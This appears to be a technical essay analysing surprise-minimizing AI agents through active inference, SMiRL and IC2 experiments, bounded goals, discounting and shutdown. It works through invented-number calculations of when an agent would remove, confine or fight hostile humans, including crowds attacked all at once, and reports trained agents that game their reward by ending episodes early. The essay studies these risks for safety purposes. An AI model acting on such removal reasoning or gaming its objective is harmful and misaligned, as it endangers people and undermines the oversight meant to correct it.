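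In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue that the expectations are principled. They say animals have an optimistic bias, so the body keeps predicting adequate blood sugar during a famine, and the mismatch between predicted and actual blood sugar drives the search for food. They add that once researchers specify an organism, its surroundings and the states it needs to survive, everything else has to follow from minimizing long-term prediction error, and that this can be tested.

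Sun and Firestone point out in their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, that what counts as optimistic depends on what someone wants. They also ask about gloomy predictions. A person who expects to drink too much tonight may bring less cash or ask friends to keep watch, whereas an agent that acts to make its predictions come true ought to drink more. The formula for G avoids this problem by keeping the forecast q separate from the expectations p̃. But p̃ is then hard to distinguish from a list of desires, and the theory was meant to do without desires.

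For an artificial agent, somebody has to write that list, or the agent has to learn it. The active inference reply is therefore better read as a design proposal than as a forecast. It shows that designers could build an agent that lowers expected free energy and leaves people alone, but not that an agent instructed only to keep surprise low is likely to turn out that way.

Something similar applies to curiosity. Millidge and colleagues looked for the most natural way to extend free energy into the future while keeping it an upper bound on expected surprise. They arrived at a quantity called the free energy of the future. Its information term has the opposite sign to the one in expected free energy, so an agent that minimizes it pursues what it expects while exploring as little as possible. Because subtracting the expected information gain from this quantity gives expected free energy, they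 concluded that the curiosity in expected free energy is "present by construction". Seth and colleagues, including all three researchers from the Millidge paper, nevertheless write that the exploratory terms arise naturally from the mathematics.

Millidge and colleagues also derive curiosity from a different starting point, the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the one it desires. So there are good reasons to include curiosity, but they don't follow from minimizing surprise. Curiosity can also harm those it is directed at. An agent that values information about its neighbour has a reason to keep the neighbour's life varied, but it also has a reason to invade the neighbour's privacy, for example by reading their post.

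The choice of sign has already come up in work on safety. In *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) equipped some cars in a highway simulation with gatekeepers, programs that estimate the risk of what a car is about to do and step in when that risk passes a threshold. Every five steps, a gatekeeper simulates 128 possible futures, each ten steps long, and scores them against preferences about speed, collisions and defensive driving. Stakeholders supply these preferences, and the driving agent needn't know them. Across 1,200 simulated worlds for each set-up, they found that even a small share of cars with gatekeepers made the traffic as a whole safer.

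They recommend the expected free energy for fields like research, where exploration is welcome. For safety-critical uses they suggest the version that penalizes exploration, because it favours futures with low entropy. This is sensible on a motorway, where a gatekeeper that looks ten steps ahead and can only influence how a car drives has little opportunity to take that preference too far. In a strong agent, the same preference would be much closer to what worries people about surprise minimizers.

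### Goals that ask only for a range

Perhaps designers could give the agent modest expectations. A homeostatic goal is met as long as some quantity stays within bounds, as blood sugar does in a healthy body or the temperature does in Ashby's water bath. The argument is that an agent maximizing paperclips can always use more steel, but an agent keeping a bath at 36.5°C gains nothing by heating it further.

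An agent that expects every state in a fixed range equally has no motive to reduce variation within that range. Suppose it expects all temperatures between 36 and 37°C equally and anything outside that range hardly at all. A bath that drifts between 36.2 and 36.8°C surprises it no more than one that stays at exactly 36.5°C. But if an agent learns its expectations as SMiRL does, and its density model is a bell curve fitted to past temperatures, it always gains from holding the bath steadier, because each halving of the spread lowers its average surprise by one bit.

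A bounded goal, such as keeping a bath within a set range, doesn't remove the motive to protect that range. Suppose the bath has a 99.9% chance of staying within bounds on any given day. Its chance of doing so for a thousand days in a row is only about 37%. If the agent cuts the daily risk tenfold, with a backup heater for example, that chance rises to about 90%, and another tenfold cut raises it to 99%. Each improvement adds less than the one before, but none brings the probability to 1. However many precautions it has already taken, an agent that maximizes the probability of staying in range therefore still has a use for more heaters and thicker walls, and for keeping away anyone who might pull the plug.

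Designers could tell the agent that 90% is enough. It would then have no reason to go beyond that, but it might still use extreme means to get there if nothing made them worse than ordinary ones. A better protection would be to give it several ranges at once, including one for its own electricity use. Building a fortress around the bath would then push another quantity out of its range, which would give the agent a reason to stop. How much this protects the neighbour depends on whether any of the ranges concerns the neighbour.

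In their rejoinder, Sun and Firestone imagine a dark room with a drip that supplies the right balance of electrolytes, a thermostat, and whatever else the body needs. This "Homeostatic Room" should be ideal for an agent that expects only to stay healthy, yet most people would want to leave. The thought experiment shows how little a list of purely bodily expectations would cover. Defenders can add expectations about friends and hikes, and a designer who wants an agent to respect people's freedom would have to add an expectation for that too.

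### Two agents with one model

The argument for cooperation starts from the difficulty two agents have in predicting each other. My model of you has to include your model of me, which includes my model of you, and so on without end. *A Duet for one* (Friston and Frith, 2015) suggests that this regress disappears if both of us use the same model. I can then predict you by asking what I would do next.

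They tested this with two simulated songbirds. Each bird's model of birdsong consists of two chaotic systems, a fast one that controls the pitch and volume of the chirps and a slower one that switches the fast one between patterns. The birds take turns singing for two seconds while the other listens. If they can't hear each other, their expectations start at random points and follow unrelated paths. When they can hear each other, they synchronize almost at once. By the end of its first turn listening, a bird has inferred where the other one is in the song, and it carries on from there. Each stretch of singing continues the shared song rather than repeating the previous stretch.

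A calculation shows how much an agent could save in this way. Suppose the neighbour sings a hundred-note song every evening, chosen with equal chances from a book of sixteen. To a listener who doesn't know the book and finds four notes equally likely at every point, the song causes 200 bits of surprise. A listener who knows all sixteen songs only has to work out which one it is, and the total is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. So 98% of the surprise disappears without anyone stopping the neighbour from singing. A strong agent would learn the book quickly, which makes this a case where greater ability favours leaving people alone. (SMiRL, as with the neighbour's routine, would gain nothing from learning it.)

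*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022), a white paper from the company VERSES, proposes building on this at a much larger scale. It describes networks of people and machines in which each participant keeps its own perspective but shares parts of its model with the rest. Curiosity would lead participants to seek information, and a common frame of reference would let them pass on what they find. Collective intelligence would rest on shared narratives and goals, with people as integral participants. The paper sets out a research programme and doesn't examine what a much stronger participant would do if the others were slow to share.

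Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, describe something similar for a single user and a single computer. Each is part of the other's environment, models the other, and acts to reduce the surprise the other causes. They call this a negotiated process of mutual control. The word "control" fits because each can lower its surprise by changing the other as well as by understanding it. The paper is purely theoretical.

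### Making the other party simpler

Friston and Frith acknowledge that the simulation worked only because both birds had the same model from the start, an advantage that people and machines lack. They refer to a companion paper in which two agents come to share a model by learning, and they argue that this follows almost automatically because both agents try to predict what they hear. They leave deceit aside, and the birds in their simulation have nothing to fight over.

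When two different models converge, at least one of them has to change. Friston and Frith observe that one of the main purposes of communication is to let one person change another. After their own conversations, Frith's concept of free energy had changed a lot and Friston's only a little. If one party is far more capable and persuasive than the other, the shared model could be almost entirely its own. The stronger party would have to choose between learning its neighbour's whole repertoire and teaching the neighbour a much smaller one.

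Learning the book leaves 4 bits per song, which further study can't remove because they come from the neighbour's freedom to choose. They would disappear if the neighbour gave up fifteen of the songs. That reduction is small compared with the 196 bits that learning saves, but it recurs every evening. Cooperation therefore removes most of the reason to interfere with the neighbour, but an agent with a long enough horizon may still act on the rest.

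Friston and Frith explain how two singing birds synchronize by saying that coupled systems settle into a small subset of their possible joint states, and that reducing surprise makes this subset smaller still. The state of one bird then constrains the state of the other. Both birds give up some independence, but the equations allow one to give up more than the other.

In human societies, the benefits of reducing uncertainty can be shared unequally. In *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers*, Albarracin, de Jager and colleagues (2025) use active inference to analyse power among people. They argue that a simple story such as "us versus them" spreads easily because it reduces a complicated world to something predictable and easy to process. They distinguish shared scripts, whose implications people understand at least roughly, from coercive scripts, which people follow even though these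 often don't reduce their own uncertainty in the long run. In their view, today's dominant strategies minimize uncertainty for very few people.

Designers could count the weaker party's surprise as well. In the highway simulation, gatekeepers add up the free energy of neighbouring cars before they decide, so a car may not speed up if the group would be worse off. An agent that counted only its own surprise would not be considerate in this way. This doesn't fully protect the neighbour's songs, though, because a neighbour who has learned to expect only one song is no longer surprised to hear nothing else. The joint total can therefore also be low after fifteen songs are gone.

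## What trained agents did when different things had to stay predictable

Researchers have trained surprise minimizers in small simulated worlds where something keeps moving, and recorded whether the agents got away from it or stopped it. Which variable the agents had to keep predictable explains much of what they did, but an agent also needs a means of stopping the moving thing and some way to discover that stopping it helps.

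### Tetris, Doom and a cliff edge

*SMiRL* tested agents in worlds where disruptions happen on their own. One was a Tetris board four squares wide and ten high, with three-square pieces that kept dropping onto it. The density model stored how often a block had occupied each square. The agent got no points for clearing rows, but after 3,000 rounds of training it played almost perfectly and without losing, about as well as an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. Two novelty-seeking agents got worse with training because they kept making new patterns of blocks instead of clearing them.

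In two scenarios from the video game Doom, the agent learned to dodge fireballs thrown by enemies. A simulated humanoid that started out sliding towards a cliff at one metre per second learned to brace itself against the ground and stop at the edge. On a small platform moving backwards, it learned to jump forward. On a pedestal, it learned to keep its balance while random forces pushed it and boxes flew at it. Surprise minimization reduced falls in all three humanoid tasks, across 12 training runs per task.

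In these worlds, the agents had little chance to choose between hiding and suppression. The Tetris agent saw the whole board and couldn't stop the supply of pieces, and the humanoid couldn't stop the boxes from coming. Both agents dealt with each disturbance as it arrived, much like Ashby's fencer.

The researchers had to stop the agents from keeping surprise low by ending games early. In Doom, the agent learned to end the game as quickly as it could, because a new game returned it to a familiar scene. In Tetris, it could keep entropy low by stacking pieces in a single tower and losing early. The researchers made the Doom player invulnerable during training, and when a Tetris game ended, they cleared the board but let the episode and its record of states continue.

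They also started some episodes with the record already filled with a picture of a Tetris board showing a box or a checkerboard pattern, and the agent arranged its pieces to match. This is a small working example of built-in expectations. The reward formula was the same, but the agent now worked towards a state that they had chosen for it.

### Measuring how unstable a world is

To tell in advance where surprise minimization would produce interesting behaviour, Berseth and colleagues compared three agents in each environment: a surprise minimizer, a novelty seeker and one that acts at random. They added up two differences:

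gap = (H_novelty − H_random) + (H_minimizer − H_random).

H is the estimated entropy of the states each agent visits. In a static world, random actions change little, so a surprise minimizer can't get H far below the random agent's, while a novelty seeker can get it far above, and the gap is positive. In an unstable world, H is already high without the agent trying to raise it, and the gap is negative.

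| Environment | Novelty seeker minus random | Surprise minimizer minus random | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom (DefendTheLine) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Assault (Atari) | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| Gravitar (Atari) | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk (Atari) | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

(The paper gives no unit, and the size of the numbers depends on how much of the screen the density model covers, so they are best compared within a row.)

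In Gravitar, the surprise minimizer cut entropy by 26.5, more than twice as much as in Tetris. The gap is positive only because the novelty seeker raised entropy by even more, so a positive gap doesn't mean that there is nothing to suppress. The gap measures the balance between opportunities to lower entropy and opportunities to raise it, and a strong agent might find opportunities that a small one misses.

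Hiding and suppression can also occur together. In Assault, the agent stayed out of the way on the left of the screen and was good at shooting down ships.

### Accepting surprise now for less later

HauntedHouse is the closest match to the example of the storm and the shelter. The agent starts on the left of a map with enemies chasing it. The enemies can't enter a room on the right, but the doors on the way there are in different places in every episode, so the agent encounters surprises while looking for them. A trained agent searched for the doors anyway. Its surprise was higher early in the episode and much lower afterwards.

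With only its own reward, the surprise minimizer explored too little to reach the safe room, so Berseth and colleagues had to add a bonus for visiting places it had rarely been. The objective favoured the long-term plan once the agent had found it, but did little to help the agent find it. A strong surprise minimizer could work out such a plan from its model of the world, without first finding it by chance.

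The agent in the safe room left its pursuers free to run about outside, which is avoidance, at some cost in early surprise.

### Four ways to score a belief

Rhinehart and colleagues varied the target variable directly. Their agents see only part of their world through a camera and maintain a belief about the rest. The researchers built four rewards from this belief, including their main proposal, IC2 ("Intrinsic Control via Information Capture"). As before, q is the agent's current belief and q̄ is the average of its beliefs so far in the episode. The forecast p is what the agent expected just before its latest observation.

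- Certainty is E_q[log q]. It is high when the agent knows how things stand at the moment.
- Niche creation is E_q[log q̄]. It is high when the agent's current belief is sharp and matches what it has usually believed, which makes it the equivalent of SMiRL for beliefs.
- IC2 is E_q[log q̄ − log q], or −KL(q‖q̄). This is niche creation minus certainty. Subtracting certainty rewards a broader current belief, which is meant to encourage exploration.
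- Information gain is E[KL(q‖p)], averaged over the previous belief. It is high when an observation tells the agent something it had not foreseen.

The neighbour with four possible actions makes the differences easier to see. The table gives the long-run reward per step in bits.

| The neighbour | Certainty | Niche creation | IC2 | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acts at random, out of view | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
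| acts at random, in full view | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| follows a routine the agent knows | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| is locked indoors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The certainty column shows why that reward does not penalize predictable change. When the neighbour follows a known routine, the agent's belief moves from "garden" to "music" to "out" to "in", but the agent is certain at every step. The formula contains only the current belief, so changes in belief do not affect the reward, and the agent would gain nothing by locking the neighbour up. Even a random neighbour does not lower the reward as long as the agent can keep watching.

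Like a SMiRL agent, an agent rewarded for niche creation gains nothing from learning the routine, because the niche-creation formula compares each belief with the average. Its loss falls to zero only when the neighbour is confined. An agent rewarded for information gain has the opposite incentive, because it receives 2 bits per step from a free, unpredictable neighbour and nothing from a confined one.

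IC2 has a loophole, because in theory an agent could get as much reward by never looking at the random neighbour as by locking it up. If the agent never looks, its belief is equally vague at every step and therefore always matches its average belief.

### Particles, monsters and a bouncing box

Rhinehart and colleagues tested the rewards in three kinds of environment. TwoRoom is a grid with one empty room and one room of moving particles, which the agent can permanently freeze by tagging them. The small version has 25 cells and two particles, and the agent sees the nine cells around it. The large version has 225 cells and five particles, and the agent sees 25 cells. In DefendTheCenter, a Doom scenario, the agent stands in the middle of a round arena and can only turn or shoot as monsters close in. In OneRoomCapture3D, a box bounces around a large room, and the agent can freeze it or pin it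 against a wall.

The researchers evaluated each method after 5 million steps, with three random seeds and 50 test episodes per seed. Episodes lasted 100 steps in TwoRoom, 500 in the arena and 150 with the box. They compared the four rewards, and the sum of niche creation and information gain, with several alternatives. One was SMiRL with the camera image treated as the state, which minimized the surprise of observations. Another picked actions at random. An "oracle" that had privileged information or the game's own reward showed roughly what was achievable.

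| Agent | Particles frozen, small TwoRoom | Particles frozen, large TwoRoom | Time box captured | Monsters killed | Particles in view, small TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95% | 58% | 73% | 28.2 | 66% |
| Niche creation + information gain | 92% | 67% | 84% | 0.0 | 94% |
| Niche creation | 50% | 0% | 39% | 10.0 | 46% |
| Certainty | 6% | 0% | 29% | 7.2 | 1% |
| Information gain | 0% | 26% | 57% | 0.2 | 55% |
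| SMiRL on observations | 25% | 11% | 46% | 7.6 | 27% |
| Random actions | 61% | 27% | 54% | 14.2 | 28% |
| Oracle | 98% | 89% | 95% | 28.0 | 91% |

The random agent is the baseline. It froze 61% of the particles in TwoRoom by accident, because the grid is small and tagging is one of only six actions. SMiRL froze 25% and often stayed in the empty room. It also killed about half as many monsters as the random agent. An agent that had only its own observations to keep predictable therefore tended to hide, as expected.

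The information-gain agent watched. In the small TwoRoom it kept the particles in view about twice as much as the random agent did and froze none. In the arena it turned until a monster was close and then swung the camera back and forth around it, killing almost nothing. A dead monster would have had no more news to give. (It did keep the box captured slightly more often than the random agent, but standing close to the box can be enough to hem it in.)

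IC2 acted against every source of disturbance. It froze nearly all the particles in the small grid. In the arena, it kept turning in one direction and shot monsters as reliably as the oracle, which had trained on the game's reward. Nobody had rewarded IC2 for freezing particles or shooting monsters. The formula would also have allowed it to remain permanently ignorant, but it didn't, and the formula alone doesn't explain why.

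Two of the results fit the theory less well. An agent rewarded for certainty should look for the particles, because it can't be sure where they are without seeing them. But in the small TwoRoom it had only 1% of them in view, less than any other agent there. Perhaps its model represented the particles poorly and produced confident but wrong estimates of their positions, which would have left the agent with no incentive to check on them.

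The other is niche creation, whose score, like IC2's, depends on the average of the agent's beliefs. By itself, it froze fewer particles than random actions did in the small TwoRoom and none in the large one. In the arena, it shot the monsters it could see at the start, then turned left and right over the area it had just cleared, so that few new ones came into view. A score based on visited beliefs thus led to thorough suppression only with an added term that made the agent explore. Even then, the result depended on the world. Niche creation combined with information gain did very well with the particles and the box but killed no monsters.

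In the box experiment, IC2 tended to walk up to the box and freeze it. The agent with the added information gain tended to pin the box against the wall without freezing it, so the box kept bouncing back and forth in a tiny space. The researchers suspect that the remaining movement had some value to this agent as information. If they are right, a small change in the reward was enough to make an agent trap a disturbance instead of permanently stopping it.

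Trapping the box made things worse for the agent at first, as suppression does in the locked-up neighbour calculation. In one episode plotted step by step, the IC2 and niche-creation rewards fell while the agent approached the box and rose once the box was trapped. The researchers note that the stable arrangement makes up for this early loss only if the episode is long enough.

These experiments used very small environments whose designers had supplied the means of suppression. A single action froze a particle permanently, without penalty. In the arena, the agents had a gun but could not negotiate or build a fence. The particles bounced off walls by a fixed rule, and neither they nor the monsters learned from what the agent did. The experiments therefore show that changing the target variable can switch an agent from hiding to suppressing disturbances when suppression is easy. They did not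 test cases where suppression took a lot of effort or resources, or where the source of disturbance adapted to the agent's attempts to stop it.

### Later tests with butterflies

Later researchers repeated the basic finding with agents that see everything. In the butterfly world of Hugessen and colleagues, the agent always observes the whole map, so it cannot look away. Their small map was a weak test because even a random agent caught most of the butterflies. On a 32-by-32-cell map, the random agent caught few, and the surprise minimizer learned to hunt. An adaptive agent, which could choose between minimizing and maximizing surprise, settled on minimizing there and caught more than half. These agents trained for 10 million steps, with five seeds.

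In 2026 Furutanpey and Dustdar used the small map again, with 15 seeds but only 250,000 steps of training. Their surprise minimizer caught 2.71 butterflies per episode, only slightly more than a random walker's 2.29, perhaps because the training was so short. A novelty-seeking agent caught more, at 3.26, and an agent trained with their own method, which rewards learning and penalizes noise, caught 3.47.

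They attribute their method's success to how it counts situations. It treats a map with three butterflies left as different from one with four, so every catch produces a new situation. An agent can therefore remove moving things out of something like curiosity. Although we would expect a surprise minimizer to catch butterflies on this map, catching them isn't good evidence that an agent is one.

### When something else is learning too

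Unlike particles, people learn, and they may come after an agent that hides from them. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) tested something similar by having two learning policies take turns controlling one body. The Control policy is rewarded, like SMiRL, for unsurprising observations. The Explore policy is rewarded for how surprising Control's observations are during Control's next turn, which encourages it to leave the body where surprises are likely.

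The test world consists of rooms, some dark and some with lights that change colour at random. The paper proves a formula that shows what an observation-based agent can do there. If every observation reveals which room the agent is in, then

entropy of observations = average flicker within rooms + entropy of the rooms visited.

Suppose a light in one room shows one of four colours at random, which gives 2 bits of entropy, and the agent splits its time evenly between that room and a dark one. The light then contributes 1 bit on average and the choice of room adds another, for a total of 2 bits. If the agent stays in the dark room, both contributions are zero, so it has no reason to interfere with the light.

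Plain SMiRL accordingly either stayed in dark rooms or turned to face the wall. Control also began by going to a dark room. Explore then learned to walk the body back to the flashing lights. Control responded by learning to lock a door, which made the lights harder for Explore to reach. It did this even though its target variable was still only its own observations.

So a hiding agent can gain a reason to interfere when another learner keeps forcing it out of hiding. This supports the earlier concern about the people who might open the door to the agent's dark room. But the result applies only partly to people. Explore was designed to cause as much surprise as possible, which few people try to do. Because the two policies shared a body, Control could block a route but had no separate agent to lock up. The researchers also made preparation easier by counting only the surprise in the second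 half of Control's turn, so a detour to fetch a key might go unpenalized.

Kaiser and Hamann (2024) used many more agents in *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise*, placing 100 simulated robots on a grid. Each robot could turn or move one cell forward, but couldn't enter an occupied cell. It had 14 sensors for the cells around it and a small neural network that forecast the sensors' next readings. An evolutionary algorithm selected controllers by how accurate these forecasts were, averaged over the swarm.

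Unlike SMiRL's reward, this score does not penalize regular change, so a swarm that moved in a predictable pattern could have scored as well as one that stood still. But most of the patterns that evolved were static. The robots clumped together on crowded grids. On emptier ones, they often spread out and turned on the spot, or formed pairs and lines in which they blocked one another from moving forward. Perhaps stillness was the easiest pattern for small networks to predict, in which case stronger predictors might allow more movement.

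Sensor accuracy also affected how the swarms arranged themselves. On a grid of 20 by 20 cells with perfect sensors, half of the evolved swarms formed pairs or lines and 40% dispersed. When the researchers made the sensors wrong 15% of the time, so that robots could no longer rely on their view of a neighbour, every swarm dispersed.

The pairs and lines resemble the trapping that Rhinehart and colleagues expected among several IC2 robots, but they aren't a real test of that prediction. Kaiser and Hamann gave all 100 robots the same controller and scored them together, so no robot could gain at another's expense, and being stuck was good for both members of a pair. A test would need robots with separate controllers and separate scores, including some robots that would do better if they stayed free.

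None of these worlds contained people. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) describes a program trained to set hourly electricity prices for simulated office workers. The researchers rewarded it mainly for a low energy bill and added SMiRL's reward with a small weight. They point out that this addition rewards the program for keeping people's energy use the same from day to day.

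With a weight of 0.12 on the surprise term, the program learned its task in about half the time, roughly 50,000 steps instead of 110,000, and made the workers' consumption more regular using only prices. The simulated workers moved their consumption out of the expensive hours, and the program learned to rely on this, so much of the demand piled up just before those hours began. The bill was low and the pattern was steady, but the researchers acknowledge that such peaks would be bad for the grid if many buildings had them. At weights of 0.25 or more, the program did worse at its main task than with no surprise term.

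## When removing a source would pay, and where shutdown fits

In the particle worlds, suppression took almost no effort. But a person can resist, escape or call for help, so an agent that would gain from someone's absence still has to weigh the drawbacks of an attempt and its chance of failure against its other options. An example with invented numbers shows what the comparison depends on.

### One neighbour, four responses

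Take a neighbour who causes 2 bits of surprise per step. That is as much as the neighbour who picks among four actions at random, but here a better model could explain some of the choices. The agent looks T steps ahead and picks the response with the lowest expected total:

- Leaving the neighbour alone costs 2T bits.
- Studying the neighbour costs 20 bits at the start, while the agent tries out models that turn out to be wrong, and 0.5 bits per step afterwards.
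- Shielding costs 10 bits while the agent builds a wall, and 0.2 bits per step still get through.
- Removal costs 60 bits up front, since a struggle is itself hard to predict. It works with probability q, and the neighbour then causes no more surprise. If it fails, the neighbour turns hostile and causes 5 bits per step, as much as someone who chooses at random among 32 actions.

The expected cost of removal is therefore 60 + 5(1 − q)T bits.

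| Response | Up front | Per step | Total after 50 steps | Total after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 0 | 2 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Study | 20 | 0.5 | 45 | 520 |
| Shield | 10 | 0.2 | 20 | 210 |
| Remove, q = 0.9 | 60 | 0.5 | 85 | 560 |
| Remove, q = 0.99 | 60 | 0.05 | 62.5 | 110 |

Over a thousand steps, an agent that succeeds nine times out of ten does best to build the wall, and removing the neighbour is even worse than studying. An agent that succeeds 99 times out of 100 does best to remove the neighbour, although the neighbour is just as unpredictable.

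To find the break-even point, write C for what an alternative costs up front and c for what it costs per step. Removal is cheaper once

T > (60 − C) / (c − 5(1 − q)),

provided that the bottom of the fraction is positive. Against studying, with q = 0.99, that gives 40/0.45, or about 89 steps. With q = 0.9 the bottom is zero. Both responses then cost 0.5 bits per step, and removal stays 40 bits behind forever. Against the wall, removal needs about 333 steps at q = 0.99 and never catches up at 96% or below.

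Greater ability raises q but also lowers c, so it both strengthens and weakens the case for removal, as it does under Ashby's law. If the wall let through only 0.1 bits per step, removal would have to succeed more than 98% of the time to be worth considering at any horizon.

Small changes to the agent's options can also change which one is best. The agent could build the wall and also study what comes through it. If studying cuts the remaining surprise by three quarters, as it does for the neighbour when there is no wall, the total is 30 bits plus 0.05 per step, or 80 over a thousand steps, which is less than for removal at q = 0.99. But the agent could also try removal first and build the wall only if removal fails. If the wall again stops nine tenths of the surprise, the total for removal comes to about 65 bits, which is lower than 80. That assumes the wall holds against someone the agent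 has just attacked, who, unlike the weather, has a motive to get through it.

### When the wall stops helping

All this assumes that the agent only needs to keep its observations predictable. If it needs to keep the state of the world predictable, the wall doesn't help, because the neighbour still does four different things behind it. Shielding then produces a total surprise of 10 + 2T bits, which is worse than doing nothing.

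Studying also fails if the agent works like SMiRL and gains nothing from learning a routine. If its target is the whole world, only two responses in the table remain: leaving the neighbour alone and removal. Removal is then the better choice after 40 steps, even at q = 0.9. Changing the target variable can therefore lower the success rate that removal needs over a thousand steps from 97%, the rate needed to beat the wall, to about 61%.

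Even then, removing a source has to work better than milder forms of control. The robot that changed lanes early got another driver to settle into a habit. For a surprise minimizer, a driver with one habit is as good as an absent one, because both are predictable.

### Horizon and discounting

Most reinforcement learning agents use gradual discounting instead of a sharp horizon. They multiply the reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so a constant penalty of c per step adds up to c/(1 − γ). *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) uses γ = 0.99 and describes it as a horizon of roughly 100 steps. In the example, 1/(1 − γ) replaces T. With γ = 0.99 and q = 0.99, the total penalty is 65 bits for removal, 70 for studying and 30 for the wall, so the agent builds the wall. With γ = 0.999, it removes the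 neighbour.

Designers could therefore make removal unattractive in this example by choosing a discount factor below about 0.997. That threshold depends on the other numbers, though. If a more capable agent could remove the source for 15 bits instead of 60, removal would break even with the wall after 33 steps, and γ = 0.99 would no longer be low enough to make it unattractive. A low discount factor also makes the agent worse at everything that needs patience, including building shelters.

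The source may not last as long as the horizon either. A visitor who leaves after 30 steps causes 60 bits in all, and removing the visitor would cause 61.5 bits even at q = 0.99. An agent that plans a million steps ahead therefore still has no reason to remove this visitor.

### Noise, crowds and the last sources

Some surprise comes from sources that no response can reduce, such as heat noise in the agent's own sensors. If that noise adds 3 bits per step, every total in the table rises by 3,000 bits over a thousand steps and the ranking stays the same. Irreducible noise therefore doesn't make the agent more likely to give up on the neighbour or to target the neighbour.

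The calculation changes more with a crowd. With a hundred such neighbours, one wall still incurs 10 bits and lets through 20 bits per step in total. Removal now incurs 60 bits per person, and the attempts may not be independent. Suppose the agent removes neighbours one at a time, and the first failure alerts the rest and turns them hostile. Even at q = 0.99, the agent removes only about 63 people on average before that happens. The remaining 37 cause about 186 bits per step, hardly better than the 200 bits from all hundred before any turned hostile. For removal to beat the wall over a thousand steps, each attempt would have to succeed about 99.94% of the time.

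An agent that could act against all hundred at once, with a plan that works 99% of the time, would avoid the problem. Its expected surprise after the struggle would be 5 bits per step, compared with 20 for the wall. Being numerous therefore protects people much better from a gradual campaign than from a sudden one.

People who act alike also cause less surprise in total than people who act independently. If two neighbours always do the same thing, they might cause 2 bits of surprise per step together, and removing one wouldn't reduce that, since the other would be just as unpredictable as before. This holds only if the agent's model captures the link between them. In several of its environments, *SMiRL* used density models that treat each part of the state as independent. Such a model would count 4 bits for the pair, so removing either neighbour would lower the agent's measured surprise by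 2 bits.

The claim that the agent would suppress every source needs more support than a good case for removing one neighbour. If removal is certain to work but adds 60 bits of surprise, then over a thousand steps it reduces total surprise only for sources that add more than 0.06 bits per step. Over a million steps, that threshold falls to 0.00006 bits. With an endless horizon and no discounting, the threshold would be zero, so removing any source of ongoing surprise would eventually reduce the total, provided the agent could remove it permanently while adding only a finite amount of surprise.

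But most removals need upkeep. A locked-up neighbour needs a guard, and guards are not perfectly predictable either. A neighbour who departs from a known routine once in a thousand steps causes about 0.011 bits of surprise per step, while a guard robot that breaks down once in 500 steps causes about 0.021. Replacing the neighbour with the guard therefore increases total surprise over any horizon. An agent that adds up its surprise correctly stops when the next removal would cause more surprise than it prevents. Some sources will remain at that point, and they tend to be those that are hardest to reach, like distant stars, or those that the agent can't do without, like its own circuits.

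### Switching itself off

The table leaves out shutdown, which could give a lower total than any response listed. If the agent can switch itself off, and the sum stops when it does, its total is whatever surprise the switching causes. If that is 5 bits, the total is well below the 110 bits that the best response in the table accumulates over a thousand steps.

When outcomes are discrete, the reward, log p, is never positive, because no probability exceeds 1. Each further step therefore lowers the total reward or leaves it unchanged. If the off state isn't scored, all the steps that would have followed count as zero. This makes the off state a perfect dark room, since no way of continuing could score higher.

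In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a related result about the idealized agent AIXI. Under some of AIXI's hypotheses about the world, the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die, after which it would perceive and do nothing more. They prove that an agent that maximizes expected reward treats death exactly like a permanent state with a reward of zero.

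A version of AIXI that already knows its environment avoids an action that leads to certain death if all rewards are non-negative and bounded, but takes it if they are all negative and bounded. In the proof, dying is worth zero, while going on is worth more than zero in the first case and less in the second. Shifting every reward down by the same amount normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but here, moving rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 turns death from the worst outcome into the best.

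An example from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) illustrates the effect if its signs are reversed. In the original, a safe action gives a reward of 1 per step, while a risky one gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending everything each time. With steep discounting, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If the rewards are changed to penalties of the same size, playing safe gives a total penalty of 1 and taking the risk gives only 2/3. The agent therefore picks the action that is twice as bad at every step, because the penalties will probably end soon.

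A surprise minimizer with discrete outcomes gets zero or negative rewards, but the theorem doesn't automatically apply to it. Its reward is bounded only if its model keeps every probability at or above some minimum, as the visit-counting model does within an episode of fixed length. AIXI also can't be computed, and Martin and colleagues warn that agents people can build may behave differently.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches the chance of death. They propose treating it as ignorance, to be valued at the worst continuation the agent can imagine. For rewards between 0 and 1, the worst continuation is a reward of zero forever, so nothing changes. For negative rewards, it is the lowest reward forever, and the attraction of death disappears. An agent that reasoned this way about its own surprise would treat shutdown as leading to maximum surprise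 forever. Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

Engineers have met the same effect in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert's behaviour. In a common method, a second program estimates how much the agent's behaviour looks like the expert's, and the agent's reward is calculated from this estimate, D, a number between 0 and 1. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that these methods usually give the end of an episode a reward of zero without anyone having chosen that value. If the reward is log D, it is always negative, like a surprise minimizer's log p, and the agent does better by finishing early. If the reward is −log(1 − D), it is always positive. In a three-state example, an agent with this reward earns about 1.06 by circling before it reaches the goal, but only 0.77 by going straight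 there as the expert did.

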